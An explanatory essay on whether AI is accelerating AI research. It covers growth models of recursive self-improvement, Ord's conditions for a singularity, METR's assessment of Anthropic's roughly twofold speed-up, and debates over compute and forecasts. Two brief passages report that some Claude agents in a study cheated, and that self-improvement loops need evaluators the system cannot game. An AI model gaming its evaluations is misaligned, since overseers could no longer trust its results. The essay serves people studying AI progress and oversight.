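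The reactor also shows why the length of a round matters. A small share of its neutrons appeared after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling at that k takes about 1,156 generations of neutrons with or without the delayed ones, so the difference in speed comes entirely from the length of a generation, which is about a tenth of a second with them and less than a ten-thousandth of a second without them.

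The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separates the effort that goes into improving a system from the system's resistance to improvement:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort}}{\text{resistance}}$$

Effort here includes how skillfully people or machines apply it. At first it comes from people, but the system supplies a growing share as it becomes more capable. Improvement speeds up only if effort grows faster than resistance. In MetaRSI-v1, resistance grew faster than effort.

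### The returns parameter r

Economists have turned this contest between effort and resistance into equations. According to Ord, several recent models of AI research start from work by the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described technological progress as

$$\dot A = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many people working at once usually produce less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

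Tom Davidson and co-authors apply the equation to AI systems that do research as well as people. In their model, A is the efficiency of the AI, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. The number of AI researchers is then that computing power C multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L, and holding C fixed because it grows much more slowly than A, gives

$$\dot A = kA^{r}, \qquad r = 1+\lambda-\beta$$

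where k is a new constant. Every doubling of efficiency multiplies the speed of progress by 2ʳ. If r is 1, the speed doubles too, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer, although progress can still be rapid. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Second doubling (months) | Third doubling (months) | Ten doublings, about 1,000-fold (years) |
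|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 20.2 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 5.8 |

With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 years. An r above 1 occurs exactly when λ, which measures the value of additional AI researchers, is larger than β, which measures how quickly the problems get harder.

Economists can estimate the balance from the past. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that

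$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

If effort in some field doubled every 24 months and efficiency every 18, the ratio would be 24/18, or 1.33. r would then be above 1, but finding its exact value also requires an estimate of λ. If λ were 0.6, for example, β would be 0.45 and r would be 1.15.

Such estimates are fragile because "research effort" could mean salaries, the number of researchers or the computing power they use, and each may have grown at a different rate. The trend may also change, because the easiest efficiency gains come first. Ord also points out that a model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards the model as a kind of lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

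### Whether experiments hold back the researchers

Adding AI researchers does not by itself add chips to test their ideas on. Many AI experiments are training runs, and a company with ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips cannot do ten times as many runs.

How much this matters depends on how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, extra researchers achieve nothing once the chips are fully used. If researchers and experiments instead contribute equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each, ten times as many researchers speed up progress by a factor of 3.2. In the example with an r of 1.15, the square root halves the benefit of additional AI researchers, from 0.6 to 0.3. That lowers r to 0.85, which would be enough to turn accelerating growth into slowing growth.

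The best reply is that greater efficiency also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of A also doubled the number of useful experiments that the same chips could run, r would return to 1.15. That is plausible for research on small models, but the benefits of some improvements appear only at full scale, where companies tend to use any savings to train a larger model. The argument therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Such experiments can mislead, as shown by the research method that failed to produce a clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

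Chalmers expects a general shortage of resources to matter less. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but thinks foreseeable supplies would last for many generations of AI+. Lambert expects a minor delay because people decide which projects get computing power, and he doubts that AI companies will let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of it entirely on their own.

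### The complexity brake

A broader objection is that intelligence gets harder to understand as science advances. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called this the "complexity brake". In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) used it against the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. They argued that scientific understanding of the human brain would have to accelerate massively to meet that timetable, and they saw no sign that it was doing so.

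AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes Allen's argument step by step and objects that it offers too little support for its claims about the pace of progress. Settling those claims would take comparable measures of how far brain science and AI have come and how fast they are moving. Developers have since built very capable models without a detailed theory of the brain, so the part of Allen's argument that assumes AI needs such a theory is now much weaker.

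The complexity brake, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, could still apply to AI research. Lambert supports it by quoting a passage that cites the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen since. But technology kept improving throughout the twentieth century. According to Ord, Jones's explanation is that better technology supported a larger population, which offset the brake. In Jones's equation the brake is β, and a large β slows progress only if research effort fails to keep up, but AIs that do research could multiply far faster than people.

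Lambert replies that adding more agents will help less than it seems. One researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents working in parallel, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks for them every day. AI systems could take over this organising, but he expects them to reach the same limit soon. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions, as some of the Claude agents in Anthropic's April study did. Both points are reasons to think that λ is small.

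Lambert lists three requirements for recursive self-improvement: models keep producing improved models, each improvement leads to a larger one, and friction does not use up the gains. He accepts that AI already does much of the engineering and will automate basic experiments. But he expects friction to undermine all three and progress to look more linear than exponential, which he calls "lossy self-improvement".

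The frictions he describes are real, but his forecast does not follow from them. He does not estimate their size, and a trend is linear only relative to a scale, as the chess ratings show. In the model with r, linear growth requires r to be zero, which means that harder problems cancel out the entire benefit of more efficient AI researchers. That is a much stronger claim than that friction exists. He also doubts that AI will soon discover new paradigms, such as models that keep learning during use, but past growth rates are a poor guide to that type of discovery.

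### Growing faster than an exponential without reaching infinity

With r above 1, the model of Davidson and co-authors reaches infinite efficiency on a definite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since some limit would take over first. He examines what would have to happen for growth even to head towards a singularity, and finds that the usual equation makes this look too easy.

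This is partly due to the form of the equation. In a model where the growth rate of A depends on a power of A, all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this isn't true in general. If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, it eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at all times. Such cases are rare as long as improvement is continuous.

Real improvement comes in rounds, however, because a new model cannot help with research until developers have trained it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If no round can be shorter than, say, a week, a year contains at most 52 rounds. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however quickly the gains grow. With six-month rounds, the series with gains of 10, 20, 30 per cent and so on would still reach 67 times its starting level in five years.

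A singularity therefore has two separate requirements. If Tₙ is the length of round n and ΔAₙ is the gain in that round, then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The first requirement means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, each half as long as the one before, meet it because the whole series takes only 24 months. Rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, where round n takes 12/n months, do not meet it. They also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length has no limit. The second requirement is that the gains add up to more than any fixed amount, which can happen even if each gain is smaller than the last.

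Far exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A, but the duration of the rounds shrinks only as 1/n, so there is no singularity. In another, each round adds only 1/n to A, but the duration shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n to the power of 1.01, and there is a singularity.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both requirements. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, reaching a singularity after four years. In practice, each new generation of chips has taken more labour and money than the last, and factories need time to produce it.

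Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Developing the next method of printing chips can take decades, and improving the initial training of a model takes months. Changing a harness can take seconds, but harness changes are only a small part of what makes AI better at AI research, and he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own harness around a fixed model is very unlikely to "take off towards infinity". This matches the harness-tuning experiments, where most gains levelled off within a few rounds.

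He thinks a different sequence is plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and progress becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it approaches some limit and levels off. That limit could be far below the best possible intelligence, for instance if the AI runs out of useful training data.

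Early measurements therefore cannot settle whether an explosion is under way. Monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent would be faster than exponential but would not show that growth was heading for a singularity. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is some evidence against it, but r could change later. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

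### What a bounded loop would have to become

An intelligence explosion in the strong sense does not require infinity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes the best-known version as a claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. For a bounded loop to turn into such an explosion, it would have to meet all of these conditions:

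1. **Recursion:** The loop improves its own improver, and later rounds use the improved version.
2. **Evaluation:** Its evaluator can still tell better from worse when the system surpasses human experts, and the system can't raise its score by gaming it.
3. **Breadth:** The gains extend to every skill that AI research depends on, including the choice of questions and the design of evaluations.
4. **Returns:** The system's ability to find improvements grows faster than their difficulty, and continues to do so until the system is far beyond human ability.
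5. **Resources:** Computing power, data and experiments do not become so scarce that they cancel out this advantage.
6. **Time:** The rounds do not lengthen enough to offset the growing gains. Growth towards infinity would also require them to shrink rapidly towards zero.
7. **Transfer:** Skill at improving AI brings other important abilities with it.
8. **Continuation:** People and AI systems keep the loop running.

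Chalmers thinks the last condition is the most likely to fail. People might decide against creating AI+, or design it not to want to create successors. An AI+ might also conclude that a more intelligent successor would not be in its interest. He doubts a ban could hold indefinitely, because a country that feared the technology would be even more worried about a rival developing it.

The conditions for an intelligence explosion are demanding, but AI research can become dangerously fast without meeting them all. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress at today's pace every year.

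## Whether AI is speeding up AI research as a whole

Narrow improvements can add up. If twenty separate changes each cut training time by 1 per cent, as AlphaEvolve's kernel did for Gemini, together they cut it by about 18 per cent. But multiplying the published gains doesn't give a reliable estimate of the effect on a whole company, because two tools may fix the same problem, and a faster kernel doesn't shorten the time a team spends deciding what to train. The alternative is to ask whether the company's models improve faster than they used to, and how much of the change is due to AI.

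### Code, surveys and benchmark scores

Anthropic published several company-wide figures in June 2026, in its essay *When AI builds itself*. They measure different things from each other and from benchmark trends, and each can rise without research getting faster:

| Measure | Figure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | Claude may write what engineers would have written anyway |
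| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the level of 2021–2024 | The code may be longer or less useful |
| Staff survey of output | 4 times | People may misjudge their own speed |
| Trend in benchmark scores | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before | The gains may not extend to work that is hard to grade |

The last figure comes from an outside assessment in November. When Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April, it said that its speedup from AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and that AI had helped mostly with engineering, not research judgement.

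The eightfold increase in code has had the closest analysis. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, asks how much more research it could represent. Suppose researchers used to spend a share α of their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by a factor of

$$8^{\alpha}$$

Kwa sets α at one half, which would make AI as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast. The choice of α matters a good deal, since setting it at one third would lower the factor to 2.

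The estimate depends less on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and discussion. If code is a very poor substitute, researchers will move time from coding to the other work, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for the company to end up with eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same total. The estimate stays close to 2.83 over a wide range between these cases.

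The figure does rule out the extreme in which other work is a strict bottleneck. If it were, and coding took half the time, sensible researchers would at most double their code, even with an infinitely fast coding agent, because any more would be useless to them.

This argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that people don't write more code just because it has become easy. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves an increase of 4.4, and the square root of that gives an uplift of 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave an increase of 2.7 and an uplift of 1.6. Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably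 above 2, with about 2.5 as a reasonable estimate, but acknowledges that others at METR disagree.

A researcher who works faster does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, is the source of a formula that much of the later debate uses:

$$\text{speed of progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

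L is research labour, including work by AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If C stays the same and researchers work 2.83 times as fast, which is Kwa's figure, progress is 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would require researchers to work 3.5 times as fast.

By the same formula, if AI multiplied everyone's work by four, progress would be more than twice as fast, which contradicts what Anthropic said in April. Either the survey answers were too high or people meant something narrower, such as the number of documents and programs they produce. Greenblatt thinks a true fourfold speed-up is very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at about 1.6 times.

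There is good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. They had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff, and the tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

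### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to look at how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt at this inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

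The evaluators saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but did not try those models themselves. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This date matters because a model can help to build its successor long before the public sees it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models continue the faster trend. This makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, as one could from the public models alone.

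METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to compare. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. As with chess ratings, whether progress speeds up depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

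The measured acceleration depends just as much on the starting period. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 12, the later rate is about 1.6 times as fast as normal. Brinsa notes that METR considered such a slow period possible.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The lower figure is a reason not to treat 1.9 as the speed-up of the whole industry.

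METR's overall conclusion also draws on its interviews and other internal data. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

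The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

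In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern if the evidence describes how to make AI research faster, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement as a result.

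METR had some reasons to be tactful and disclosed them. It wrote that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. But METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and said where redactions affected its findings. The assessment is therefore much better evidence than a company's own announcement, though weaker than a study with public data.

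It also revealed a difference between what Anthropic believed and what it published. In August, the company's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from data in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the company's estimate was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

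### How much of the credit belongs to computing

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of what METR attributed to AI may instead be due to research computing, which runs the experiments that come before a large training run.

His argument starts from Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI multiplies the work of researchers by K. They now have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip is worth more to the company, which has a strong incentive to buy more. If chips cost the same however many it buys, the best choice is to multiply research computing by K as well. The speed of progress then rises by

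$$K^{0.55}\times K^{0.45} = K$$

If one compares the exponents, labour accounts for 55 per cent of this combined effect and computing for 45 per cent. Applying that split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to computing, and the remaining 20 per cent is still due to other causes. At the current pace, each year brings roughly one extra year of progress, measured at the old rate. METR judges that AI contributes nearly ten months of that extra year, while Tadepalli's calculation puts the contribution at a little over five.

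The argument exposes a real gap, but the claim that AI's share is below half depends heavily on the price of computing. Extra chips are scarce, and a company that takes them away from paying customers loses revenue. Suppose the cost of each additional unit of computing rises by a factor of 2 to the power of γ whenever the company doubles the amount it uses. In the same model, AI's share of the combined effect becomes

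$$\frac{0.55+\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

If the cost of each doubling is constant, γ is zero and the share is 55 per cent. If each doubling costs twice as much as the last, γ is 1 and the share is about 78 per cent, which would give AI 62 per cent of the whole acceleration. AI would account for more than half of the whole acceleration if the cost rose by more than about 15 per cent per doubling.

The calculation also assumes that Anthropic adjusted its computing fully within the period. A company that was slow to obtain chips would have gained more from labour and less from computing. Tadepalli says his main result does not depend on the exact formula. Computing will account for some of the gain in any model where experiments matter, but data are needed to determine how much.

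The public data are too coarse to test Tadepalli's argument. Testing it would require knowing whether Anthropic's spending on computing for research has grown faster since October 2025 than it did before. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total also includes computing for customers and for large training runs.

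The answer also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more research computing only because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra chips, and in that sense the whole combined effect is due to AI. But if a government capped research computing, the company would lose the part that came from chips even if its AI stayed as good. Tadepalli is interested in the effect of such a cap, and concludes that his result favours rules that restrict research computing.

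The distinction matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than computing power or other inputs, must plausibly be the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In early November the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

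### What people still do

In its June essay, Anthropic said that people still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. According to Bot Mutiny, METR similarly found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers saw "signs of life".

AI can speed up research by helping to write the code for experiments. A researcher interviewed by METR recalled that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone. With AI's help, they now try far more. But someone still has to decide which experiments to run on the available chips.

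A hypothetical team has 30 ideas a month, three of which would work, and enough computing power to test ten. Its engineers used to have time to code only ten. A coding agent can now code all 30, but the team can still test only ten. If the team picks those ten at random, it finds one good idea a month on average, as before. If it could recognise the good ideas in advance, it would find all three. Better judgement would therefore help this team more than any further increase in coding speed.

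Anthropic has tested whether Claude is acquiring such judgement by having it choose the next step in a piece of research. Claude's score rose from 51 to 64 per cent. However, Anthropic selected the cases, so they are not a random sample of its researchers' decisions, and the control result was about 20 per cent. The rise is some evidence that Claude's choices are getting better. The 64 per cent score is much harder to interpret, because another selection of cases could have given a very different figure, and it does not show that Claude makes better research decisions than people nearly two times in three.

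A stronger test would pick decisions at random from current projects, record what Claude and the researcher would each do before anyone knows the outcome, and then try both options. Trying both is expensive, and it may take months to find out that a research direction was a poor choice. The same difficulty limits narrow loops to tasks that can be scored quickly and automatically. A company can train a model to write code that passes tests, but it has few examples of research decisions that anyone can mark as right or wrong.

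Researchers also have to determine whether results can be trusted. Some of the Claude agents in Anthropic's April study cheated. If agents produce ten times as many results, people will have ten times as many to check, unless AI can also check them reliably.

Human judgement may not stay a bottleneck for long. AI's judgement may improve with general ability, as many other skills have, and a company can partly replace judgement by testing more ideas if each test takes little time and compute. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. That forecast extends a trend in AI's share of the work, which could slow even if models keep improving at the same rate, because the remaining tasks may be harder to hand over than the earlier ones.

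### What the forecasts assume about compounding

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, draws the most dramatic conclusion from it. She first asks how much faster researchers must be working if capabilities improve twice as fast.

AI capabilities improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms, which achieve more with the same compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for other uncertainties, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

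Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, so if computing power is fixed, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. AI would therefore have to multiply labour by four to nine to make discovery two to three times as fast.

She adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. This raises her estimate for today to perhaps 10 times, though she calls it very uncertain. A factor of 10 means that every researcher experiences ten working days in each calendar day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

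Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the figure of 12 from the staff polls. The agreement is weaker support than it looks. Her estimate is sensitive to every step, and the polls are a loose measure that METR itself treated with caution. Tadepalli's argument would also lower it considerably:

| Speed-up in finding algorithms | Labour needed if research computing grows as before | Labour needed if research computing rises in proportion to labour |
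|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 3 times |

If Anthropic bought more computing in step with the help it got from AI, researchers would need to be only two to three times as fast to explain the same progress, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. That range would be much closer to Kwa's estimate of 2.5, which is based on the code figures, than to the poll results, although Kwa's estimate is for an earlier period and counts only coding.

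Cotra's second step is about the future. If better models speed up researchers even more, the researchers will produce the next models sooner, and those will speed them up again. She writes that if acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The word "if" is important, because METR's estimate of the present pace is compatible with very different futures. In these three hypothetical cases, progress runs at twice the old rate for the first half-year:

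| Pace in each half-year, compared with the old rate | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Progress after two years, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed-up fades | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 2.9 |
| The speed-up stays the same | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| The speed-up compounds | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 8.1 |

No one could distinguish these three cases from a measurement in the first half-year. Even in the second half-year, an interval as wide as METR's, from 1.5 to 2.8, would include the first two cases and nearly reach the third. By Cotra's reasoning, the speed-up would fade if AI's contribution stayed constant while ideas got harder to find, so a fading speed-up does not show that AI has stopped helping.

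The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also sharply shortened its forecasts in its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the contributor who expected it soonest gave even odds of its arriving before 2029. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

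How much compounding this requires depends on how far away the goal was. At twice the old pace, 26 months of progress would take 13 months, so a forecast of such AI at the start of 2029 would move to the end of 2027 with no further acceleration. A forecast of 2032 would move that far only if the pace kept rising. The earlier forecasts presumably already included some speed-up from AI, so a steady doubling would bring their dates forward by less than this calculation suggests.

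The forecast that AI will beat experts at virtually all tasks soon after it replaces the best AI researchers requires a stronger assumption, that the automated researchers will keep finding improvements quickly and that those improvements will carry over to work outside AI research. METR's benchmark trend doesn't measure either, and it covers a year in which people still directed the research.

The best argument for compounding is that METR looked for bottlenecks and, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether this finding depends on plentiful computing, steady progress in research judgement or something else. If it depends on computing, compounding would be expensive. Anthropic's spending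 already grows fourfold a year, and a speed-up that doubled repeatedly would require research computing to grow much faster still.

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research could be too low or too high. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which was much too low if METR is roughly right. But in the controlled experiments where systems improved their own improvers, the gains shrank from round to round, which suggests that a speedup could fade. These experiments are weak evidence about how long Anthropic's acceleration will last, because they kept the tasks and, in most cases, the model fixed, whereas Anthropic can add new data, new chips and new ideas from its staff.

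### Evidence that could separate the expectations

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought together experts who disagreed about these questions. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, reports no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off as AI takes over more of the research. It also warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

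METR's assessment is compatible with both views. Someone who expects an explosion will see a doubled pace as the early part of a rising curve. Someone who expects a plateau can accept the same figure but argue that AI has sped up the engineering, which was the easy part, and that judgement and experiments will now determine how fast research goes. Both could also accept that Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code. CSET concludes that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

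If AI took over nearly all the engineering and the pace of progress stopped rising, that would support the view that other parts of research are the bottleneck. If the pace kept rising while research computing grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence for compounding. Distinguishing these cases requires figures for both progress and research computing over several successive periods. Ord's proposed reports on generation times would also show whether the rounds of development are getting shorter.

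To assess AI's judgement, a company could also record how often it adopts research directions that AI proposed, and how those directions turn out compared with the ones people chose. If a growing share of AI's proposals led to better models, this would show that AI was taking over the part of the work that people still do. An increase in the number of proposals alone would mean little. To measure AI's effect directly, the company could give randomly chosen teams an older AI model for a few months and compare their results with those of other teams that have the same computing power, though this would slow the chosen teams down.

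At the time of the workshop, CSET found that such information depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and recommended collecting it more systematically. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed three public measures: how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people can oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The third measure would help test Tadepalli's argument if it separated the computing power used for research from that used for training and for serving customers. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company.

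The next step is to repeat METR's analysis with the same method and see whether the 1.9 figure has risen or fallen. That will get harder as models improve. METR notes that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated, so models have little room left to score higher.
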